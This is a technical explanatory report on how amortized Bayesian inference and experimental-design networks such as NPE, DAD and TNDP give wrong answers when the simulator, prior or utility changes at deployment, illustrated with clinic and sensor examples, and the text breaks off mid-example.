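# How amortized inference and experimental design networks fail when the model or the utility changes at deployment

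## How networks learn to infer, choose experiments and predict outcomes

Amortized inference is a technique in Bayesian statistics and machine learning for estimating unknown quantities from data. Researchers train a neural network once on many simulated datasets, and the trained network can then estimate those quantities from new data in one forward pass (a single run from input to output), which often takes milliseconds. Astrophysicists, neuroscientists and psychologists use it when they can simulate how hidden quantities produce data but cannot easily work backwards from the data. Related networks choose which experiment to run next or predict the outcome of an experiment that nobody has run yet.

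Such a network learns from simulations. If it chooses experiments, its builders may also have trained it to pursue a particular goal. If the simulator later proves wrong or the goal changes, the network's weights stay the same, and its answers can be badly wrong without any outward sign.

### From a prior to a decision

Suppose a doctor must decide whether to give a patient an antibiotic. The type of infection, θ, is either bacterial or viral. Say 30% of patients with these symptoms have a bacterial infection. This gives the prior, p(θ), which describes what the doctor knows before any test. A quick test comes back positive in 90% of bacterial cases and 20% of viral ones. These rates give the likelihood, p(x | θ), the probability of the data x, here the test result, for each type of infection. The prior and likelihood together make up the assumed model.

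We can simulate patients from the assumed model by drawing each patient's state from the prior and then a test result from the likelihood for that state. The distribution of these results is called the prior predictive distribution. In this clinic, 41% of the simulated results are positive (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2).

When a real patient tests positive, Bayes' theorem gives the posterior, p(θ | x), by multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling. The chance of a bacterial infection becomes 0.27 / 0.41, or 66%. A negative result would have lowered it to 5%. The posterior also gives a predictive distribution for future tests. After a negative first test, a second would come back positive with probability 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.2, about 0.24.

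None of this tells the doctor what to do. For that one needs a utility, a function u(θ, a) that scores each action a in each state:

| | Bacterial | Viral |
|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic | 80 | 60 |
| No antibiotic | 0 | 100 |

The rule in Bayesian decision theory is to average each action's scores over the posterior and take the action with the highest average, which is its expected utility. Before any test, the antibiotic averages 66 points and waiting averages 70, so the doctor waits. After a positive test, the antibiotic averages 73 and waiting 34, so the doctor prescribes the antibiotic. After a negative test, the averages are 61 and 95, so the doctor still waits. The test is worth having because a positive result would change the decision.

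### Training a network to infer

The arithmetic is quick with two states, but scientific simulators can have many continuous parameters, and often they produce data without giving a formula for the data's probability. Deistler, Boelts and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation-Based Inference*, illustrate a solution with a thrown ball. The unknown θ is the throwing angle, and the simulator returns the distance, with some random tailwind and measurement error. They draw 1,000 angles from the prior, simulate a throw for each, and train a network on the pairs of angles and distances. Given a distance of 13 metres, the trained network returns a posterior with two peaks, because a low throw and a high one can both land there.

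This is neural posterior estimation (NPE). The network, q, takes in data and puts out a probability distribution over parameters, and training adjusts its weights φ to make the following loss as small as possible:

L(φ) = E [ −log q_φ(θ | x) ], with θ drawn from p(θ) and x from p(x | θ)

Each training step draws a parameter from the prior, runs the simulator with it, and feeds the simulated data to the network. The loss is the negative log of the probability that the network assigns to the parameter that produced the data, so it grows as that probability shrinks. In the clinic example, 66% of the simulated patients with a positive test have a bacterial infection. If the network outputs a probability q of bacterial infection for these patients, its average loss on them is −0.66 log q − 0.34 log(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 0.66. A flexible enough network trained on enough simulations therefore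 learns the posterior without anyone having to apply Bayes' theorem.

The important detail is which distribution the average runs over. Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks*, derive the loss from what a user would actually want, namely a small gap between the network's posterior and the exact one, averaged over real datasets:

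E over p\*(x) of KL[ p(θ | x) ‖ q_φ(θ | x) ]

Here p\*(x) is the distribution of real data, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. Nobody can compute this expression, because there are too few real datasets and the exact posterior inside the brackets is unknown. The derivation therefore replaces p\*(x) with the prior predictive distribution p(x). Drawing x from p(x) and then θ from the exact posterior gives the same joint distribution as drawing θ from the prior and then x from the simulator, so the unknown posterior drops out and the NPE loss remains.

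Training on simulated data instead of real data does no harm if real data follow the prior predictive distribution. If they don't, the user applies the network to a different population of datasets from the one it was optimized for. This difference is called the simulation gap, and the training loss does not measure it because the loss is computed without real data.

Most applications first pass the data through a summary network, which compresses a dataset of any size into a short vector. The rest of the network computes the posterior from that vector. Training adjusts both parts together, so the summaries keep the information that helped distinguish parameter values in the simulated data.

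These networks make inference much faster. Schmitt and colleagues mention a psychological study by von Krause and colleagues with more than a million datasets, which would have taken years to analyze with conventional sampling. But the training prior is built into the network, so changing that prior requires retraining, according to *GenSBI* (2026), which describes a software library for such methods.

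### Training a network to choose experiments

So far the data simply arrived. Often the experimenter can choose what to measure, and then needs a way to score an experiment before running it. The usual score is the expected information gain (EIG), which Dennis Lindley proposed in 1956. For an experiment with design ξ and outcome y it is

EIG(ξ) = E over p(y | ξ) of [ H(p(θ)) − H(p(θ | ξ, y)) ]

where H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The doctor's prior has an entropy of 0.61 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). After a positive test the entropy is 0.64, slightly more than before, since 66% is closer to a coin toss than 30% is. After a negative test it is 0.20. Weighted by how often each result occurs, the test removes 0.23 nats. A single result can increase uncertainty, but the average over results never does. That average, though, uses outcomes that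 the assumed model generates. EIG is the information an experiment would bring if the model were true.

Computing EIG is slow because each imagined outcome requires its own posterior calculation. In a sequence of experiments, the conventional method repeats the whole optimization after each result, which is too slow when, for example, a survey participant is waiting for the next question. *Deep Adaptive Design* (DAD; Foster, Ivanova and colleagues, 2021) moves the work to before the experiment. It trains a design policy, a network π that maps the experiments and outcomes so far to the next design.

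Training runs on simulated histories. The algorithm draws a parameter θ₀ from the prior, lets the policy pick a first design, simulates the outcome from the likelihood, hands both back to the policy, and carries on for a fixed number of steps T. It then scores the whole history h and adjusts the policy's weights to raise the score. The score comes from a theorem in the paper: the information gains of the separate steps add up to

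I(π) = E [ log p(h | θ₀, π) − log p(h | π) ]

The intermediate posteriors cancel, so only the start and the end of the experiment matter. This also lets the policy plan ahead. The paper illustrates this with the task of cutting a line into three equal pieces with two cuts. A method that optimizes each cut on its own first cuts at one half, which makes three equal pieces impossible, while a method that plans for both cuts starts at one third.

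One term is still out of reach, p(h | π), the probability of the history averaged over all parameters. Foster and colleagues approximate it with L further parameters θ₁ … θ_L drawn from the prior, which they call contrastive samples. The result is sequential prior contrastive estimation, or sPCE:

sPCE = E [ log ( p(h | θ₀, π) / ( (1/(L+1)) Σ p(h | θ_ℓ, π) ) ), ℓ = 0 … L ]

sPCE in effect measures how much better the true parameter explains the history than L random alternatives do. On average it never exceeds the real information gain, and it approaches that gain as L grows, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/L. The true parameter θ₀ contributes one of the L + 1 terms in the sum, so the ratio cannot exceed L + 1, and sPCE cannot exceed log(L + 1) however informative the experiment is. With 5,000 contrastive samples this limit is about 8.5 nats, and sPCE needs more than 50,000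 to reach 10.9 nats.

In a test of locating two hidden signal sources from 30 measurements, DAD reached a lower bound of 10.9 nats on information gain, against 8.8 for both the best fixed set of measurement points and a conventional method that re-optimized at each step. DAD took 0.05 seconds to compute all 30 choices, while the conventional method took 8,963 seconds. In a second test, DAD measured a person's impatience by choosing questions of the form "£R today or £100 in D days?" It gained 5.0 nats in 20 questions, and a partly customized conventional method gained 4.5. Foster and colleagues suggest that DAD does better, despite being trained in advance, because the conventional method has to rely on rough posteriors at each step and does not look ahead.

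These gains were measured on simulated participants and sources, drawn from the same prior and likelihood used to train the policy. They show that DAD optimizes its objective well, but the paper does not examine how much information it collects from a system that behaves differently.

### Training for the decision

The doctor wants information for a purpose, and the best experiment depends on that purpose. *Optimal experimental design*, a survey by Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk (2024), treats expected information gain (EIG) as one of many utilities that an experimenter could average over simulated outcomes. In one example, a single sensor measures a substance that spreads from an unknown source and drifts with a current. The best sensor position for learning about the source differs markedly from the best position for predicting the later concentration at a particular spot, which also varies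 from spot to spot.

Huang, Acerbi and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design for Decision-Making*, build a network that aims at the decision directly. They borrow the idea from loss-calibrated inference, which spends the accuracy of an approximate posterior where the decision needs it. Their score for an experiment is the decision utility gain (DUG), the rise in the expected utility of the best available action:

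DUG(ξ_t, y_t) = max_a E[ u(y_Ξ, a) | h_{t−1}, ξ_t, y_t ] − max_a E[ u(y_Ξ, a) | h_{t−1} ]

The utility here depends on y_Ξ, the outcomes at all possible designs, whereas the doctor's table used the hidden state θ. A doctor can choose a treatment from the predicted responses to each one without determining the underlying biology. The expectations are therefore over the predictive distribution.

In the clinic, a positive test raises the best expected utility from 70 to 73 and a negative one raises it to 95, so the test is worth 16 points on average. Suppose concern about bacterial resistance then lowers the score for giving an antibiotic to a viral patient from 60 to −100. The doctor should now prescribe only if the chance of bacterial infection is above 71%, and one positive test raises it only to 66%. The doctor therefore waits whatever the single test shows, and the test's decision utility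 gain is zero. Two positive tests raise the chance to 90%, and running both tests is worth about 14 points, but a method that looks only one step ahead would never order the first.

Huang and colleagues' Transformer Neural Decision Process (TNDP) must both predict outcomes and choose experiments that account for later steps. It is a small Transformer, the architecture behind large language models, and its input has four parts.

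- The context set holds the designs tried so far and their outcomes.
- The prediction set holds designs whose outcomes the network should predict.
- The query set holds the candidates for the next experiment.
- The global information input holds the step number and any facts about the task, such as the characteristics of the patient who needs a treatment.

An attention mask controls which parts of the input can influence others. Each design in the prediction set and each candidate in the query set draws on the history, the global information and itself. Candidates do not influence one another, so a candidate's raw score does not depend on which others are in the query set.

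The shared body feeds two output heads. The prediction head gives a mean and a standard deviation for each outcome, and training maximizes the log-likelihood of the simulated outcomes, much as in NPE. The query head scores each candidate and converts the scores into selection probabilities. It is trained with REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm that samples a design, observes the rewards that follow, and makes that choice more likely in proportion to them. The reward at each step is the decision utility gain. Each choice is also credited with the gains of later steps, discounted by a factor of 0.99 per step, which allows the policy to choose a first test that is useful only in combination with a second. Because the true predictive distribution is unavailable, the reward is computed from the prediction head's output instead.

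Huang and colleagues tested TNDP on several tasks. In a synthetic version of the treatment problem, with four possible treatments, the network queried past patients and then chose a treatment for a new one. Over 100 test patients, it picked the right treatment clearly more often than five methods that used Gaussian processes, a standard statistical model for unknown functions. The two strongest information-based methods took roughly 570 and 1,560 seconds to choose each query, while TNDP took 0.015 seconds. In a second task, the network searched for the three best settings of a machine learning algorithm within 50 trials, using recorded results from a public benchmark. It outperformed the other methods on all four algorithms, most visibly in the first ten trials. In a third task, recommending synthesis routes for new molecules, Huang and colleagues compared TNDP only with random querying.

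In the treatment task, replacing the query head's choices with random ones lowered accuracy, as did training it only for immediate gains. Both the learned policy and planning ahead therefore contribute to accuracy. But the test patients were generated from the same kind of random functions as the training patients, and the benchmark datasets, though new to the network, came from the same collection as the training datasets. Every task used the same utility in training and testing.

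*ALINE* (2025) also trains a policy and an inference network together, and rewards each experiment by how much it raises the log-probability of whatever quantity the user wants to know. *JADAI* (2025) jointly trains a design policy and a posterior on simulated experiments of varying length. *Action-BED* (2026) pairs a design policy with a second network that outputs an action, and trains both on the loss that the action incurs. If the policy is instead trained on expected information gain (EIG), the user still has to work out the action from the data after the experiments.

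### What training fixes

TNDP's training algorithm takes a utility function, a prior, a likelihood and the number of experiments as inputs. DAD takes the same inputs except the utility function, because it always uses EIG as its utility. In both methods, training fixes these choices in the weights.

Foster and colleagues found that a design policy trained for 30 measurements still beat its rivals when they stopped it earlier or let it run longer. The prior is harder to change. In *Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design with In-Context Knowledge Conditioning*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026) observe that existing design policies, including DAD, *ALINE* and *JADAI*, treat the training prior as fixed and have no input through which an experimenter could supply a better one. This applies even to Step-DAD, which is semi-amortized, meaning that it partly retrains the policy as real data come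 in. Their own network accepts a new prior at deployment, as a histogram for each parameter, but it still relies on the likelihood staying within the family of tasks it was trained on.

Huang and colleagues assume a correct model, as most work on experimental design does. In their list of limitations, they say that "model misspecification or shifts in the utility function during deployment could impact" how well the network performs. They ran no experiments on either problem.

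Schmitt and colleagues give the standard definition of model misspecification, under which the assumed model is misspecified if no parameter value θ\* makes p(x | θ\*) equal to the true distribution of the data, and well specified otherwise. If a new virus in the doctor's town triggers the test half the time, the model is misspecified because it allows only positive rates of 90% and 20%. The correct posterior after a positive test would then be 44%, but a network trained on the old simulator still reports 66%.

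A wrong prior, or prior misspecification, is a different fault. Suppose the test works as advertised, but the doctor moves to a hospital where 60% of such patients have a bacterial infection. Each patient still fits one of the two states, so the model is well specified in the sense just given, yet the correct probability of bacterial infection after a positive test is now 87%. Kelly, Warne and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, distinguish faults in the data-generating process from conflicts between prior and data, whereas Deistler and colleagues put both under one heading. Deistler and colleagues give the example of a thrown ball. If a gust of wind carries the ball further than any simulated throw, the fault is in the simulator, which left out the wind. If someone throws the ball backwards, the fault is in the prior, which excluded that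 angle.

*Simulation-based Inference for Cardiovascular Models* (2023), whose simulations represent a healthy population, argues that the harm from a wrong prior becomes insignificant if the prior covers the real population or the data are highly informative about the parameter. The clinic example illustrates the second condition, since after three positive tests the two priors give 98% and 99%. But this argument concerns exact posteriors. Schmitt and colleagues point out that a network is trained on only finitely many simulations, most of them from regions the prior makes likely, and may have learned little about other regions. If the hospital's patients come from one of those other regions, the network's answer can be wrong even where the exact posterior under the same prior would have been nearly right.

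Finally, utility shift is a difference between the utility used in training and the one that matters at deployment. The doctor's worry about resistance is an example. The prior, likelihood and posterior stay correct, and the test's EIG stays at 0.23 nats, but the value of running it once falls from 16 points to zero. The utility is part of TNDP's reward, so it affects which experiments the policy chooses. The doctor can quickly recompute the final decision by applying the new scores to the predictions, but those predictions still depend on tests chosen by a policy trained on the old scores. With DAD, the mismatch can exist from the start if the policy learned to maximize information about θ but its user needs to choose a treatment.

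## Why a wrong model makes the network's inferences wrong

Suppose a sensor measures a quantity θ ten times. The assumed model draws θ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then adds independent normal noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 to each reading. The true θ is 0. The first nine readings are 0 (real readings would scatter, but zeros simplify the arithmetic), and on the tenth the sensor sticks at 60. The model doesn't include sensor faults, so it is misspecified.

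A wrong model can cause two errors. The model's exact posterior can be far from the truth, and the network's output can be far from that posterior.

### Model error and extrapolation bias

With n readings, the exact posterior in this model is a normal distribution with

mean = (x₁ + … + x_n) / (n + 1) and variance = 1 / (n + 1)

Ten readings that sum to 60 therefore give a posterior mean of 5.45 and a standard deviation of 0.30, which puts the true value 18 standard deviations from the mean. The calculation is correct. Under normal noise, a reading of 60 is extremely improbable if θ is 0 and less so if θ is 5, so Bayes' theorem shifts the posterior towards higher values of θ. The model error is the distance between the truth and the exact posterior of the assumed model.

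More data would not reduce it. Kelly and colleagues explain that the posterior of a misspecified model normally settles on a "pseudo-true" parameter, the value at which the assumed model comes closest to the real data in Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the sensor sticks at 60 one time in ten, the pseudo-true value is 6, and after 1,000 readings the posterior mean is 5.99 with a standard deviation of 0.03. Kelly and colleagues warn that a pseudo-true value may have no practical use, particularly when the data contain outliers, because this divergence is very sensitive to them.

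If a network trained by neural posterior estimation (NPE) is given the same ten readings, whose mean is 6, its training data will almost certainly have included nothing like them. In the prior predictive distribution, the mean of ten readings has a standard deviation of 1.05, so a mean of 6 is about 5.7 standard deviations above the expected value. Only one simulated dataset in roughly 190 million has a mean that high, and all ten readings in such a dataset would lie near 6.

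A network might give the exact posterior for means up to 3 but have an output that flattens beyond that. For the faulty readings, it would give 2.7, with the usual standard deviation of 0.30. The exact posterior is centered at 5.45, so the network approximates it badly, but 2.7 is closer to the truth than 5.45.

That was luck, because training does not determine the network's output outside the range of the training data. Another network with the same training loss might continue upwards to 8 or drop to −4. In *The Statistical Accuracy of Neural Posterior and Likelihood Estimation*, Frazier, Kelly and colleagues (2024) use the term "extrapolation bias" for this kind of departure from the exact posterior.

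A network can have a low training loss and still be badly wrong on extreme datasets, because the loss is an average over simulated datasets. In the sensor example, an exact network would have an average loss of 0.220 nats. If the network's output were instead flat for dataset means above 3 or below −3, the average would rise only to 0.223, since about 4 simulated datasets in 1,000 have a mean that extreme and most of those are only slightly past the cutoff. Even with 10,000 simulated datasets for validation, the average varies randomly by about 0.007, which is enough to hide the difference. Yet on the dataset with the stuck reading, the divergence between the exact posterior and the network's is 41 nats.

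Most simulated datasets fall in what Schmitt and colleagues call the model's "typical set", the datasets whose probability is close to what one would expect from the model. In high dimensions, this set can be a small part of what the simulator could produce. A flexible network is guaranteed to learn the exact posterior even for rare datasets, but Mishra, Habermann and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data* that this guarantee holds only in the limit of infinitely many simulations. With any finite number, the network's answer for data outside the simulated range can be arbitrarily far from the exact posterior.

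### Why conventional sampling stays with the model

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) is the conventional way to sample from a posterior. In its simplest form, the algorithm starts at some value of θ, proposes a nearby value, and multiplies prior by likelihood at both. If the product is higher at the new value, the algorithm moves there. If the product is lower, the algorithm moves with a probability equal to the new product divided by the old one. Over many steps, the visited values form a sample from the posterior.

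If such a chain starts at the flattened network's answer, 2.7, and proposes 3.0, it moves there, because the product of prior and likelihood is more than 5,000 times higher at 3.0. It keeps moving to higher values until it fluctuates around 5.45. Every step uses the ten real readings, and the calculation doesn't depend on how often the simulator would produce such readings, so it doesn't matter that they are rare.

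Kühmichel, Olischläger and colleagues (2026) draw the same contrast in *BayesFlow 2*, which describes a software library for amortized inference. An MCMC sampler that has converged returns the assumed model's posterior by construction, even if that posterior represents reality badly. Under a simulation gap, a network's output may no longer correspond to any coherent Bayesian update of the model, so it is unclear what its estimates and uncertainties mean.

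MCMC avoids extrapolation bias but keeps the full error from the wrong model. In the sensor example, it returns 5.45. MCMC also needs a formula for the likelihood, which many simulators lack. Some methods train a network to approximate the likelihood and then run MCMC on the approximation, but this brings back extrapolation bias because the learned likelihood may be wrong for unusual data.

Even so, a predictable error has some value. Chatha, Bu and Zelner (2026), in *Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation*, note that with enough data MCMC arrives at a wrong but interpretable estimate, the pseudo-true value. They add that theorists have proved something similar for the simplest forms of approximate Bayesian computation (ABC), which simulates data for many parameter values and keeps the values whose simulated data fall close to the real data.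 They know of no such guarantee yet for neural methods.

If the assumed model gives a dataset a probability of exactly zero, the exact posterior is undefined, because Bayes' theorem divides by zero. The network still produces an answer. *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations* (2024) found that networks trained on samples from a prior tend to behave unpredictably on such inputs. In the sensor example the posterior is always defined, because normal noise gives every reading some probability, however small.

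### Why the stated uncertainty gives no warning

A network won't necessarily give a wider posterior for strange data. In the sensor model, the exact posterior has a standard deviation of 0.30 for any ten readings, because the variance depends only on the number of readings. A well-trained network therefore learns to output 0.30 for every dataset, and it still outputs 0.30 when the sensor sticks.

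The width of a posterior measures the remaining uncertainty about θ if the assumed model is right, so it does not show whether the model is right or whether the network's training covered data like these. In some models the correct width varies with the data. The network must then extrapolate the width as well as the centre, and nothing ensures that any error makes the posterior too wide rather than too narrow.

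The usual tests before deployment also miss the problem. In simulation-based calibration, a researcher simulates datasets with known parameters, runs the network on each, and counts how often its intervals contain the true value. Kühmichel and colleagues point out that this check usually takes hundreds of simulated datasets, and that amortization lets it run with little compute. With 300 datasets, the flattened network in the sensor example would go wrong on about one. Kelly and colleagues note that the validation loss misses the problem as well, because here it is computed on further simulations instead of the held-back real data used in ordinary machine learning.

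Schmitt and colleagues add that a posterior from a misspecified model can look legitimate. Misspecification also weakens the common check of simulating data from the fitted posterior and comparing them with the observed data, because the check relies on the same posterior that may be wrong.

### How inference degrades as the simulation gap widens

In work published between 2021 and 2024, Schmitt and colleagues measured extrapolation bias on problems where they could also obtain the exact or nearly exact posterior. The simplest problem is estimating the two means of a two-dimensional normal distribution from 100 observations. They trained a network with a standard normal prior and unit noise, then tested it on data from simulators they altered in small steps. They shifted or widened the prior, changed the noise variance, or replaced a growing fraction of the observations with draws from a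 different, skewed distribution.

The network's posterior mean was close to the exact one when the test data matched the training model, and it generally moved further away as each alteration became more severe. When the noise changed, inference stayed fairly accurate if the summary network produced two summaries, the minimum needed to recover two means, but the errors were larger if it produced four.

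The sensor example suggests why. The exact posterior depends only on the average of the readings, so a network that keeps only the average is unaffected by anything else unusual about them. A network with spare summaries may also record how widely the readings scatter. The scatter hardly varied in training, so the network never had to learn to ignore unusual values of it. But the spare summaries also allowed Schmitt and colleagues to detect that the noise was wrong.

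Their second problem comes from psychology, where the drift-diffusion model explains how long people take to choose between two answers by assuming that evidence accumulates as a random walk until it reaches a threshold. The network had to infer five parameters, including the speed of accumulation, the threshold, and the time spent on things other than deciding. Real participants sometimes guess at once or let their minds wander, which the model leaves out. Schmitt and colleagues imitated this by replacing 10% of the simulated reaction times with very fast responses, very slow ones, or an equal mixture of both.

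For each condition, they compared the network's posterior on 100 datasets with the posterior from Stan, a widely used MCMC program, under the same assumed model. They measured the difference using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two distributions that can be estimated from samples of each.

| Data | Distance between the network's posterior and Stan's: median (95% interval) |
|---|---|
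| No contamination | 0.25 (0.13–0.56) |
| 10% slow responses | 0.55 (0.23–1.01) |
| 5% fast and 5% slow | 1.90 (0.83–3.18) |
| 10% fast guesses | 2.66 (1.44–3.40) |

Fast guesses increased the distance about tenfold, and slow responses increased it only about twofold. Schmitt and colleagues do not explain the difference, but a likely reason is that no response in this model can be faster than the non-decision time. A single very fast guess therefore forces the exact posterior toward a lower value of that time, however many ordinary responses suggest a higher one. If this explanation is right, Stan's posterior is badly wrong here, and the table, which measures only extrapolation bias, does not show whether the network's answer is any further from the truth than Stan's.

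Schmitt and colleagues also trained a network on a large model of the early COVID-19 epidemic in Germany, then gave it epidemics simulated from three reduced versions of the model. One version lacked the effect of public interventions, another the process by which cases are observed, and the third a group of infected carriers. When the test used five epidemics, the network's summaries almost always revealed the difference from the full model. The researchers did not measure the error in the posteriors, so the experiment cannot show how much these omissions harm the estimates.

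*Investigating the Impact of Model Misspecification in Neural Simulation-based Inference* (Cannon, Ward and Schmon, 2022) reports the first benchmark of several neural methods under misspecification. It compares NPE with neural likelihood estimation (NLE), which learns the likelihood, and neural ratio estimation (NRE), which learns the likelihood divided by the overall probability of the data. In the opening example, which is similar to the sensor example, the simulator draws 100 values from a normal distribution with unknown mean θ and standard deviation 1, then returns only the sample mean and sample standard deviation. To create a simulation gap, Cannon and colleagues added noise with standard deviation σ to the 100 values.

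At σ = 2, the three methods gave different wrong answers, and the NPE and NLE posteriors did not overlap, even though the model error was modest. The extra noise has a mean of zero, so the sample mean is still a sensible estimate of θ. The exact posterior remains centred close to it, though its standard deviation is 0.10 when it should be 0.22. But the observed standard deviation is now about 2.2, and in training it stayed so close to 1 that 2.2 is about 17 standard deviations away. The exact posterior does not depend on this number, which carries no information about θ under the assumed model, but the networks' estimates did. A network that reproduced the exact posterior would have been nearly right here, unlike in the stuck-sensor case.

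The full benchmark covers three models and five levels of misspecification, with 50 observed datasets at each level:

- the normal model above, with added noise
- a model of stock market volatility, in which Cannon and colleagues multiplied a stretch of 16 values by 5, 10, 15 or 20 to imitate a sudden shock like that of February 2018
- a standard test problem with five parameters, again with added noise

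Each method was scored by how much of the exact posterior its credible regions covered. A 90% region should cover 90% of the exact posterior on average. If it covers less, the network is overconfident.

As misspecification increased, the networks generally became more overconfident, and their coverage varied more between trained networks. The direction of the decline was the same for every random seed, but the exact error was unpredictable, so one could not subtract it afterwards. Changing the architecture made no qualitative difference. Averaging the posteriors of several networks helped in most settings but not reliably, and a training method designed to improve generalization helped some algorithms but made others worse.

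Plain ABC was more robust on two of the three problems. Its posteriors stayed conservative at every level on the normal model with summaries, and they became only slightly overconfident at the highest level on the five-parameter problem. On the volatility model ABC was overconfident too, and no method was satisfactory at every level.

### When more simulations help

Frazier and colleagues explain why NPE and ABC can behave so differently. NPE learns a single map from every possible summary to a posterior, without using the observed summary in training. ABC uses only the simulations that land near the observed summary. If the simulator rarely produces summaries near the observed one, NPE has to extrapolate from distant examples, whereas ABC discards them. The drawback of ABC is the number of simulations it needs. In one of their tests, on inclusions in steel, it needed over ten million, more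 than ten times the largest number they used for NPE.

They also prove that, under certain conditions, the NPE posterior concentrates on the right parameter value as the data grow. The main condition is compatibility, which means that the model can reproduce the observed summaries at some parameter value. The prior must also have enough mass around that value, the network must have had enough training there, and some technical conditions must hold. Under the same conditions, the network's posterior has the correct uncertainty if the exact posterior does.

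Compatibility is a weaker requirement than a correct model because it concerns only the summaries. In the sensor example, the mean reading of 6 is far outside the simulated range, but the median is 0, which is entirely typical. A network that received only the median would have given a good answer from the same faulty data. Whether misspecification causes extrapolation bias therefore depends largely on which features of the data reach the network.

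To see what happens without compatibility, Frazier and colleagues used a time-series model in which each value combines the current random shock and the two before it. The expected variance of the series under this model is 1 + θ₁² + θ₂², so it can't be below 1. They set the observed variance to either 0.99, just below this limit, or 0.01, far below it, and trained networks on between n and n² simulations, where n is the number of observations. As the number of simulations grew, the network's posterior came closer to the exact one when the observed variance was 0.99, but not when it was 0.01, because the extra simulations were no more like the observed data than the earlier ones.

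A common remedy is to concentrate the training simulations near the observed summary. *Preconditioned Robust Neural Posterior Estimation for Misspecified Simulators* (2026) finds that this reduces the risk of extrapolation but cannot eliminate it. If the summary lies outside the range that the simulator effectively covers, there are no nearby simulations to concentrate on. The problem also affects model comparison. According to *Improving the Accuracy of Amortized Model Comparison with Self-Consistency* (2025), networks that estimate which of several models best explains the data can be arbitrarily wrong when some of those models are misspecified.

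A severe mismatch can still produce a good answer. Kelly and colleagues fitted a simpler time-series model, with one parameter θ between −1 and 1, to data from a stochastic volatility process. The model cannot produce a variance below 1, but they calculate that the data's expected variance is about 0.0007. Successive values in the data are uncorrelated, so the sensible estimate is θ = 0. NPE gave a posterior around 0, while NLE gave one at the very edge of the allowed range. Kelly and colleagues conclude that the behavior of either method is hard to predict in such cases.

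This result and the failure at a variance of 0.01 don't necessarily conflict, because the two tests use different standards. Frazier and colleagues measured the distance to the exact posterior, whereas Kelly and colleagues asked whether the answer made sense. NPE may have given a sensible answer because it departed from the model's posterior, as the flattened network did with the stuck sensor. Which standard to use depends on what one wants from a posterior when the model is wrong.

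### When only the prior is wrong

Now suppose the sensor works perfectly and the true θ is 6. The ten readings scatter around 6 with unit noise, as the likelihood specifies, and their mean is 6. Only the prior is wrong, because it makes 6 extremely improbable.

With a working sensor, the exact posterior is still 5.45 with a standard deviation of 0.30, but now it is roughly right. The prior has pulled the estimate about half a unit too low, and more data would weaken that pull, as repeated tests did in the clinic. The flattened network, if it relies on the mean, again gives 2.7 for the ten readings. This is now off by more than three units, although it was nearer the truth than the exact posterior when the sensor was stuck.

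A network can still fail when the likelihood is correct but the prior is wrong, because the prior also determines which datasets appear in training. Chatha and colleagues list a bad prior and an unrealistic simulator as two causes of the same failure. For this reason, Schmitt and colleagues propose a broader definition of misspecification for simulation-based methods, which compares the real data with the whole prior predictive distribution and so counts a wrong prior as a fault of the model. In *Does Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Improve the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference?*, Elsemüller, Pratz and colleagues (2025) also trace the risk to data outside the typical set, regardless of why they fall there.

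In Schmitt and colleagues' experiments on a two-dimensional normal problem, moving or widening the prior increased the network's error much as changes to the likelihood did. In another test, a network had to infer 20 features of handwriting style from images of the digits 0 to 4 that a second network had generated. They trained it on half the normal spread of styles and then tested it on a wider spread. The typical error in the recovered features rose from 0.11 to 0.42, or from 0.12 to 0.90 when the network was also given the digit's label. These errors are measured against the true styles, so they include any error that the narrow prior would have caused in an exact posterior. For the digits 5 to 9, which were absent from training, the error without the label was between 0.75 and 0.99.

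Mishra and colleagues more recently ran a test that isolates extrapolation bias. Ten unknown means each have a standard normal prior, and the data consist of one noisy measurement of each. A formula gives the exact posterior, in which every mean has a standard deviation of 0.71 whatever the measurements. When all ten measurements were close to 2, standard NPE failed completely, producing a posterior of almost zero width around a wrong value. It also failed for larger values.

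These data are not very unusual under the assumed model. Each measurement has a standard deviation of 1.41, so a single value of 2 is unremarkable. Ten such values together are less common, but about 3% of simulated datasets lie even further from the centre. The network therefore failed on data that the simulator could easily have produced, even though the likelihood was correct and the prior was not far off.

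Mishra and colleagues argue that more simulations cannot correct these errors. That is probably too strong for data at the edge of the simulated range, given the improvement Frazier and colleagues found at a variance of 0.99. But as the number of parameters grows, more of the possible datasets lie near or beyond that edge, and covering them all by simulation quickly becomes impractical.

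## Why a wrong model leads to poor experiments

So far, this report has considered how well a network interprets existing data. A design policy also determines which data are collected. If its assumed model is wrong, it can use the whole experimental budget on measurements that don't contain the answer, and even a perfect analysis with a better model can't recover it afterward.

### One model simulates the experiments and scores them

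Deep Adaptive Design (DAD) uses the assumed model twice when training its policy. The model generates the simulated histories and supplies the probabilities used to score how strongly each history points to the parameter that produced it. Hedman, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *Step-DAD*, call this a "double reliance on the generative model" and argue that it magnifies the consequences of misspecification.

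Each use can fail on its own. If real outcomes differ from the simulated ones, the policy receives histories unlike any it trained on, and its next choice is as unpredictable as the posterior of a network that has to extrapolate. If the scoring is wrong, the policy learns to prefer measurements that are informative only in the simulator. Suppose a sensor's signal and noise both increase with temperature, but the simulator includes only the increase in signal. The policy will then favor high temperatures, where the real readings may be nearly useless. Training longer doesn't help, because the policy only gets better at maximizing the wrong score.

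The conventional method optimizes again after every result. It has no policy network that could receive histories unlike those it was trained on, but it still uses the assumed model to score candidate experiments. With either method, the experimenter usually fits the same model to the results. Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2026) point out in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* that misspecification can therefore bias both which data are collected and what is inferred from them.

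### How one wrong answer misdirects the rest

Suppose a hearing test measures the quietest volume θ that a person can hear, on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely beforehand. Under the assumed model, the person hears every tone louder than θ and none that are quieter. The best policy under this model halves the remaining interval with each tone, so every answer provides log 2, or about 0.69, nats of information.

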